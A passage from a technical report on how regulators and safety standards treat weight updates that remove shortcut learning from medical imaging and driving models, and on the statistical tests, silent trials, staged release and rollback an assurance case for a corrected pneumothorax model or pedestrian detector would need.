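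Under such rules, the manufacturer of the corrected planner would have to check whether its safety case still holds. Evidence from 10,000 simulated drives with the old weights, for example, would not automatically apply to the new ones. The rules may need more work on how large a change must be before the authority gets involved. A GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summary of working papers from spring 2026 lists "system updates and thresholds" among what appear to be topics for later revision.

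### American recalls and the British scheme

In the United States, vehicle manufacturers certify their own products, and NHTSA does not approve software updates in advance, so the developer can send the corrected planner to every car overnight. But if it determines that the old software had a defect that posed an unreasonable risk to safety, the update counts as a recall even though it is sent over the air, and the developer must file a recall report within five working days. The report describes the defect, the affected vehicles and the remedy. The manufacturer must then notify owners and report progress.

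The difficult cases are updates that a developer regards as improvements. If a company finds in simulation that its model relies too heavily on speed, and no crash has been linked to the problem, it could conclude that there was no defect and file nothing. NHTSA can disagree. In 2021 it asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall when it sent cars an update to help them detect emergency lights. But NHTSA first has to learn of the update and suspect a reason for it, which is hard when nobody outside the company knows about the shortcut.

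Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise vehicles that drive themselves legally and at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. A company called the *authorised self-driving entity* must then keep the vehicle up to that standard, so it would be responsible for the effects of an update to the model's weights. The government can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Regulations under the Act have to specify which updates the company must report. In 2025, the government was aiming to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

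### What the safety standards add

Three standards give more detailed advice on driving software than these laws do. They are voluntary unless a regulator or a customer adopts them.

ISO 21448 (2022) fits the problem most closely. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken and the software works as built, but the design is inadequate for the situation. A planner that ignores its cameras because the car's speed usually predicts the right path has such a design. The standard directs developers to look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, modify the system, and evaluate it again in known and unknown scenarios. Testing the corrected planner only in the scenario that exposed the fault would therefore not be enough. Developers should also keep watching for new triggers once the vehicle is in use.

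ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) takes the same approach to AI components. Under it, developers set safety requirements for the component, manage its training and test data as part of the safety work, and maintain an assurance argument that covers both development and operation. After an unlearning update, they would have to revisit the parts of that argument that rely on the old model, including any claim about which data influenced it.

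The 2023 edition of UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product. After a change, the developer analyses which claims the change could affect and updates the evidence for them. The standard also calls for independent assessment and for in-service measurements that can show a claim is false. For instance, a company that claims its planner responds to stationary vehicles at any driving speed would need to track how often the planner brakes late for them.

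All three help a developer produce the evidence that an approval authority, or a court after a crash, may later ask for, but none of them gives permission to release a model.

### One weight update in each system

The table follows the two corrections through the rules. The manufacturer always makes the first judgement about how important the change is.

| Corrected model | Who must agree before release | What the manufacturer files |
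|---|---|---|
| Device, United States, outside a change plan | FDA, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New 510(k), and a correction report if the aim is to reduce a risk to health |
| Device, United States, inside a change plan | Nobody, since FDA authorised the plan | No new submission, but a record of the tests, and a correction report where one is due |
| Device, European Union | Notified body, if the change needs its approval under the MDR or, from August 2028, the AI Act | Notice of the change with updated documentation, and a safety report if the aim is to reduce the risk of a serious incident |
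| Car, UN type approval | Approval authority, if the update affects what it approved | Notice of the change and any further test results |
| Car, United States | Nobody | Recall report, if the old software had a safety defect |
| Car, Great Britain | Depends on the authorisation and on regulations to come | Depends on the same |

Medical models generally face stricter checks before release than American driving models, and take longer to repair. Speed matters when the old model is dangerous. Waymo's school bus update took less than two weeks, whereas a 510(k) review usually takes months, during which hospitals may go on using the model with the shortcut. But a reviewer might catch a correction that does more harm than good, as reactive correction did for EfficientNet-B0 on images with real cues. American car companies can release an update without outside review, so only their own tests can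 catch such a correction beforehand.

The legal tests for when a change needs review depend on how much the change matters, whatever the technique, and mention neither unlearning nor spurious correlations. European texts come closest to covering these when they discuss bias. The Omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness as risks specific to AI, and MDCG expects manufacturers to identify subgroups in which a model may underperform and to look for biases that appear only after release. These duties are broad enough to cover a shortcut. But after the drain correction, a manufacturer could truthfully report overall sensitivity and specificity, along with results for a few demographic groups, without showing the reviewer whether the model still relies on drains.

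## What tests a corrected model should pass before deployment

To justify releasing a pneumothorax model whose reliance on chest drains has been weakened, a manufacturer needs an assurance case as well as a better score. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, describes how to build one in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument that links the evidence to a safety claim. AMLAS covers machine learning in general, so the manufacturer has to supply the claims specific to a shortcut.

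### An assurance case for the pneumothorax model

Scoping starts with the harm, which here is a patient going home with a collapsed lung because the model marked the X-ray as normal and the doctor trusted it. Under AMLAS, the manufacturer should describe the clinical pathway, including how closely a clinician checks the model's output, because the safety requirements depend on that pathway.

The requirements then need numerical targets. For cancer screening with X-rays, Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing the target true-positive and false-positive rates on what human experts achieve. The manufacturer needs a separate requirement for patients without drains.

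The table lists six claims. Its last column distinguishes what AMLAS requires from what is only inferred from the experiments on shortcuts and model updates.

| Claim | Main evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The old model relied on drains | Adding a drain to an X-ray raises its score | Inference |
| The new model relies on them less | The same edit has less effect, and the model finds more untreated patients | Inference |
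| No new shortcut has appeared | Results for known patient groups, and a search for unknown ones | AMLAS requires tests across known kinds of variation; the search is an inference |
| Cases the old model got right are not newly wrong | Case-by-case comparison of both models in each group | Inference |
| The gain holds elsewhere | Results from hospitals that supplied no data for the correction | AMLAS requires independent test data; using only new hospitals is an inference |
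| The shortcut does not return | The same tests after each routine update | AMLAS requires its deployment stage for every update; the specific tests are an inference |

### Showing that the model relies less on drains

A performance gap between patients with and without drains could also arise because one group's X-rays are harder to classify, so testing the first claim requires counterfactual images. The manufacturer adds drains to some X-rays, removes them from others, and measures how the old model's score changes. As a control, it edits random patches of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they tested laterality markers.

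The corrected model should respond much less than the original to the same edits. But a model that hardly responded to anything would also pass, so the manufacturer needs to test the corrected model on real cases where the drain and the diagnosis conflict, namely patients with a pneumothorax but no drain and patients who still have a drain after the lung has re-expanded.

Both models must have the same false-positive rate in this comparison. Otherwise the manufacturer could detect more untreated patients just by lowering the model's alert threshold, without removing the shortcut. Heat maps can't replace these tests, because in Pahde and colleagues' work the heat maps improved far more than accuracy did.

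### How many cases the tests need

In the hypothetical hospital test from the discussion of chest drains, the better correction raised the number of untreated patients found from 8 to 15 out of 20. If the new model found all of the original eight plus seven more, chance would be unlikely to explain the improvement. However, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from about 51% to 91%. The test would therefore show that the model had improved, but not that it was good enough.

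For very strict requirements, a simple rule gives the number of cases. If a model misses a share *p* of cases, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still consistent with a perfect result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes this "rule of three" for drug trials in which nobody suffers a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works within subgroups. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses no more than 1% of untreated pneumothoraces, the manufacturer must test it on about 300 cases with no misses. If one scan in 200 shows an untreated pneumothorax, finding 300 cases takes about 60,000 scans.

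The numbers rise quickly if the model makes any mistakes.

| Misses in the test | Cases needed for a 1% limit | Scans, at 1 case in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | 60,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | 94,000 |
| 2 | about 630 | 126,000 |
| 5 | about 1,050 | 210,000 |

Because these figures are averages, a set of 60,000 scans would contain fewer than 300 cases about half the time. The manufacturer would need about 66,000 scans to be 95% sure of having at least 300 cases.

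A model that finds 15 out of 20 untreated patients misses 25% of them, far more than 1%. A more realistic requirement might be a sensitivity of at least 65%. If the model's true sensitivity is 75%, a test on about 140 untreated patients would show that it meets this requirement roughly four times out of five. If one scan in 200 is such a case, collecting 140 of them still takes about 28,000 scans.

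Searching radiology reports for "pneumothorax" and checking only those images for drains would save the manufacturer work, but it would leave out the cases doctors missed, where a model could help most. The cases must also be independent, so ten X-rays of one patient do not count as ten cases.

### Searching for a new shortcut

*Subgroup discovery* sorts images by similarity to look for groups that nobody has labelled, then measures the model's accuracy in each. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested this in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), on 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They used the model's predictions and image features from CLIP to form 15 groups on one part of the data, then measured performance on another.

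The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and the direction of the beam. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%. Some groups had a recognisable theme, such as images taken from the side or patients with support devices, while others had no theme that could be identified from the records.

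These gaps arise partly because the method uses the model's predictions to form groups, which tends to produce extreme scores. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model had called nearly every image positive, which gave a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. Any group made up entirely of positive predictions would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, whatever the images had in common. In a test on X-rays with two planted artefacts, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag, the method correctly separated all four combinations.

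One of the weakest groups contained many patients with pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model with GroupDRO, using membership of that group in place of pacemaker labels, and balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This is a promising way to avoid labelling every device by hand, but only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so chance could account for a gain of this size.

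For the pneumothorax model, the manufacturer could sort the images into groups once and compare the old and new versions on each group. If the new version did worse on some group, a radiologist could look for a feature that its images share, and counterfactual images could then be used to test whether the model relies on that feature. Finding no weak group would be only modest evidence that the model doesn't rely on a spurious cue, because a subtle cue may not affect the features used to sort the images.

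### Right answers that become wrong

A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measure the negative flip rate:

negative flip rate = cases the old model got right and the new model gets wrong / all cases

Replacing a model can introduce new errors even when average accuracy does not change. Two copies of an image network that differed only in their random starting weights both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, but disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy was right on half of the images they disagreed on, replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of all images without improving average accuracy.

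Yan and colleagues reduced flips by training the new model to match the old model's outputs, with extra weight on cases that the old model got right. In one comparison, the flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate hardly changed (30.29% against 30.47%). But this method could undermine a shortcut correction. The old pneumothorax model got many cases right by detecting a drain, and matching its outputs on those cases would teach the new model to use the drain too. Matching the old model only on its right answers in conflicting cases would be safer, because the shortcut can't explain those answers.

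*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes a more general trade-off, in which preserving more of the old model's right answers tends to limit how much an update can improve. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) adds that flips are most likely when an update adds classes. A manufacturer would therefore do better to release a correction and a new diagnosis separately.

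The manufacturer should count flips separately in each patient group, because an update can help most patients while making one group much worse off. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of this in models that use patient records rather than images. The models listed the 20% of emergency patients most likely to need admission to hospital. The paper compared one update, which added laboratory results that only some patients had, with a model retrained on the original inputs.

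The update found more of the admitted patients overall, but it listed only 4.2% of those with no laboratory results, compared with 18.8% for the retrained model. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. Laboratory results are like chest drains in that patients tend to have them because a doctor already suspected something. Separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results recovered most or all of the loss with almost no downside. A similar fix for the pneumothorax model would need a reliable way to detect drains.

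### No detected harm is not proof of safety

A manufacturer might compare the two models in each group and release the new one if no group shows a statistically significant decline. This rule rewards small tests, because a smaller test is less likely to detect a decline. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, contrast it with a *non-inferiority* test, which puts the burden of proof on the new model. If *D* is the measured change in a group's score, ε the largest fall the manufacturer will accept, σ the standard error and *z* a constant (1.645 for 95% confidence), the rules are:

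- no detected harm: release if *D* + *z*σ ≥ −ε
- non-inferiority: release if *D* − *z*σ ≥ −ε

If the true fall is 20 percentage points, the accepted limit is 5 and the standard error is 10, the first rule would release the model 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1%. In a simulation with 32 groups and 512 cases in each, the first rule released a harmful model in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. The harmful model exceeded the limit by only a tenth, so many of these releases would have done little damage. But the first rule gives little protection against larger falls when the test is small.

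After the invented correction, the model detected the pneumothorax in 68 of the 80 patients who also had a drain, down from 76. Removing a shortcut will often make a model miss some aligned cases, and doctors might accept a fall of up to 15 points in this group because these patients already have treatment. The measured fall is 10 points, but if all eight changes were negative flips, the lower confidence limit is a fall of 15.5 points, so the model would fail the test. It would pass with the same 10-point fall in about 100 patients.

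Zhang and colleagues return to the old model whenever the new one fails a test. That makes sense when the old model is acceptable, but the old pneumothorax model misses cases in untreated patients. If its replacement fails, the manufacturer may have to restrict or withdraw the old model while collecting more evidence.

### Data that did not shape the correction

A manufacturer may try dozens of corrections and keep the one that scores best. The best of many scores is partly luck, so a correction will seem more beneficial on the data used to choose it than it really is. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured this effect by accepting every update that improved a validation score and then checking it on untouched data. On 12 clinical prediction tasks, 20% of the accepted updates did not improve the model or made it worse. Across the study's five collections of tasks, this share was 38% to 64%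 when the validation gain was at most half a percentage point, but no more than 4% when the gain was above two points.

BRIDGE, the proposed remedy, uses one part of the data to choose an update and another to test it. It accepts the update only if the lower confidence limit of the gain exceeds a set margin. This reduced the share of false improvements on the clinical tasks from 20% to zero. But those tasks came from only six sources, and the reduction is no longer statistically clear when the sources are the unit of analysis. The study also used mainly decision-tree models, so the percentages may differ for image networks. The warning about false improvements is still relevant to shortcut corrections, because some of them brought very small gains.

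AMLAS requires the manufacturer to keep the verification data away from the development team. Under its guidance, the degree of independence should match the risk and may extend to using separate engineers or organisations. A test for a shortcut needs patients from new hospitals, because the correction may have adapted to the original hospitals' scanners. The new hospitals should also differ in how strongly drains are associated with disease, since a test can't expose a shortcut that works equally well everywhere.

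Testing the correction on many patients does not make up for testing it at too few hospitals. If it helps at each of ten randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 26% of all hospitals, according to the exact version of the rule of three, which gives a 95% confidence limit. To lower that limit to 5%, the manufacturer would need to test 59 hospitals and find no failures. Few manufacturers could do this before release, which is one reason to keep testing afterwards.

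### Testing what the next update will do

The manufacturer will probably fine-tune the model again when hospitals buy new scanners. Before releasing the correction, it can fine-tune a copy on ordinary recent X-rays, in which drains and disease still occur together, and then repeat the tests with edited images and conflicting cases. Lu and Ji's restoration test gives an additional warning by amplifying whatever the model still encodes about the cue.

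If the shortcut returns in the copy, the manufacturer could change its update procedure, for example by choosing new training images in which drains are equally common in patients with and without the disease. It should also run the tests after every real update, because later images could bring the shortcut back even if the trial images did not.

Testing repeatedly on the same data makes a harmful model more likely to pass. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, developers tried 100 harmful candidates on the same test data without correcting for the number of attempts, and released one of them in 97.5% of trials. A manufacturer that fails a test, adjusts the model and tries again on the same 300 conflicting cases runs the same risk. The manufacturer can use edited images freely during development and save the rare real cases for the final decision, but each new attempt after a failure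 needs new cases or a plan fixed in advance.

### Silent trials, staged release and monitoring

In a *silent trial*, the new model runs on real cases without affecting any decision. AMLAS calls this a shadow deployment and lists it as a way to test a system in its real surroundings while a stable one remains in use. For the pneumothorax model, both versions would read every new X-ray, but doctors would see only the old version's output. The trial can expose practical faults that testing on a stored dataset would miss, such as a scanner that sends images in an unexpected format.

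Radiologists should first review the X-rays on which the two versions disagree, because those are the cases where the update would change care. They should also review a random sample of the X-rays that both versions classify as normal, since otherwise nobody would find the cases that both miss. If the new version detects a pneumothorax that the doctors overlooked, the trial needs a way to alert them, even though alerting them makes the trial less silent.

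Silent trials also take time. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 600 days to collect 60,000, while ten such hospitals would need 60 days. The old version's shortcut keeps affecting patients during the trial, so a long trial is hard to justify unless the hospitals restrict the old version's use.

After the trial, the manufacturer can release the model in one or two hospitals, then in more if the results stay within limits it set beforehand, so that a bad correction could harm fewer patients. AMLAS gives the example of a six-month hospital trial of an eye-disease system in which clinicians make the diagnosis and can override the output.

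Rollback means returning to the previous version if something goes wrong. The manufacturer has to keep the old weights, alert threshold and image processing together, since old weights with a new threshold would be a third, untested model. Rolling back also brings back the drain shortcut, so the rollback plan should specify which patients the old version may be used for.

AMLAS requires the system to monitor whether the assumptions behind the assurance case still hold and to look for erroneous outputs. Some signs are available at once, such as a change in the share of drain-free patients the model flags. Others depend on a final diagnosis, which may arrive weeks later or never. If a group of hospitals sees 20 untreated pneumothoraces a month and the model normally finds 75%, it will miss five on average. An alarm set at ten misses would go off by chance in about 1.4% of months. If sensitivity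 fell to 50%, the alarm would have a 59% chance of going off in the first month, provided somebody had discovered all 20 cases.

### What changes for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a pedestrian detector has learned to rely on the stripes of marked crossings. The cases that conflict with this shortcut are people crossing elsewhere and empty crossings. A simulator can produce nearly perfect counterfactuals by placing the same person in the same light with and without stripes.

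Deciding what to test is harder for driving models because the detector is one part of a moving vehicle. AMLAS gives the example of a car that must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. It turns this into measurable requirements, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locating them to within five pixels. If the manufacturer tested the corrected detector only against a requirement about crossings, the detector would pass without being tested for the shortcut.

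Combining several video frames also helps less when the detector repeats the same error across them. AMLAS describes a detector with 80% accuracy per frame that takes the majority result over a series. With five frames and independent errors, the majority is right 94% of the time. But a detector that needs stripes may miss the same person in every frame, which makes the majority wrong too. The manufacturer therefore has to count encounters with pedestrians instead of frames when it applies the rule of three.

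Miles on the road are a poor substitute for such tests. In 2016, the American research organisation RAND asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives its answer for the human death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same figure:

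3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years without a death to show that its fatality rate matches that of human drivers. Fortune (2016) quotes the study's co-author Susan Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. But an average over ordinary driving is little evidence of how a model handles people crossing outside marked crosswalks, and after each change to the model it is unclear how much of the old mileage still counts.

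Simulation and scenario tests let the manufacturer concentrate on the cases that matter. If the car avoids the pedestrian in all of 3,000 independent simulated encounters away from crossings, the failure rate in such encounters is at most about 0.1%. This figure applies to the road only if the simulated sensors behave like real ones, other road users react realistically, and the scenarios occur in realistic proportions. More runs make the figure more precise but do not make these assumptions more accurate. AMLAS requires evidence that the simulator represents the real environment, and warns that simulators often reproduce sensor noise, such as reflections, poorly. The manufacturer can check some scenarios on a test track, as IIHS did with reflective clothing.

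In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) show how much work a safety case takes. They applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a simulator, and published the complete safety case. AMLAS required 34 pieces of documented evidence, even though SMIRK works only in a deliberately minimal set of conditions. Borg and colleagues warn that synthetic training data particularly limit the validity of the negative examples, the objects that are not pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects someone put there, so testing in it gives weak evidence about what the detector will mistake for a person on a real street.

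A silent trial in a car is an open-loop test, because the new detector processes the same camera images as the old one but does not control the brakes. The manufacturer therefore also needs closed-loop tests, in which the new detector's output affects how the car drives. If the correction hides objects from the planner, as CADET does, the manufacturer also needs to test whether it ever hides a real hazard.

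### Withdraw, restrict, patch or retrain

If a corrected model isn't ready, the manufacturer still has to decide what to do about the old one.

| Option | For the pneumothorax model | Strongest when |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Doctors read X-rays without it | The errors are severe and staff can't tell which patients they affect |
| Restricted use | The emergency department stops using it | Staff can identify the affected patients beforehand |
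| Temporary patch | The manufacturer changes the last layer or the alert thresholds | The cue is known and the model already detects the real signs of disease |
| Full retraining | The manufacturer trains a new model on better data | The model has several shortcuts or has not learned the real signs |

Withdrawing the old model could harm patients, because it found 84 of the 100 pneumothoraces in the invented test and doctors may have missed some of those. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) argue that a biased model with clear warnings can still be useful, especially where doctors have no other decision support. They propose a "package insert", like the leaflet in a box of medicine, that lists performance by patient group. In their own tests, a model that predicts deaths in intensive care had an average precision of 0.61 overall but 0.45 for Black patients. They add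 that disclosing a model's bias must not become an excuse for leaving it unfair.

A restriction works only if staff can follow it. In this example, the restricted model would have little value, because it is most reliable for patients whose pneumothorax doctors have already treated. A restriction would work better for a shortcut tied to one scanner, since the hospital could stop using the model on that scanner's images.

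The best argument for a patch is that patients need protection now. Retraining the whole model may require thousands of new X-rays, whereas retraining the last layer needs only a small balanced set. A patch may also be the only option if privacy rules required the original hospitals to delete their data, or if the company maintaining the model never had it. Changing one layer may cause fewer negative flips than training a new network, although the experiments on shortcuts have not compared the two directly. Saving computing time is a weaker argument, since Aylapuram and colleagues found that several unlearning methods took longer than retraining. The patch needs the same evidence as a retrained model, and often the same filings, so it may not reach patients much sooner.

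Retraining is the better choice when the old network lacks the features it needs. The manufacturer can check this by freezing the network and training a new last layer on images in which drains and disease are unrelated. If that layer can't detect untreated pneumothoraces, adjusting the weights on existing features won't help. Retraining is also better if the manufacturer will keep fine-tuning the model, because a patch usually leaves the cue encoded in the network.

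Retraining on the same X-rays, however, would probably teach the model the same shortcut, and Zech and colleagues found that adding data from another hospital can introduce a new one. The manufacturer should look for patients with untreated collapsed lungs, and for patients who still have drains after their lungs have re-expanded, at every hospital that contributes data.

The manufacturer can also use these options in sequence. On the day it confirms the shortcut, it could stop emergency departments from using the old model. It could then release a patch once the tests support it, and retrain the model when it has enough conflicting cases. The patch should have an expiry date, because a temporary correction that seems to work removes much of the pressure to collect better data.
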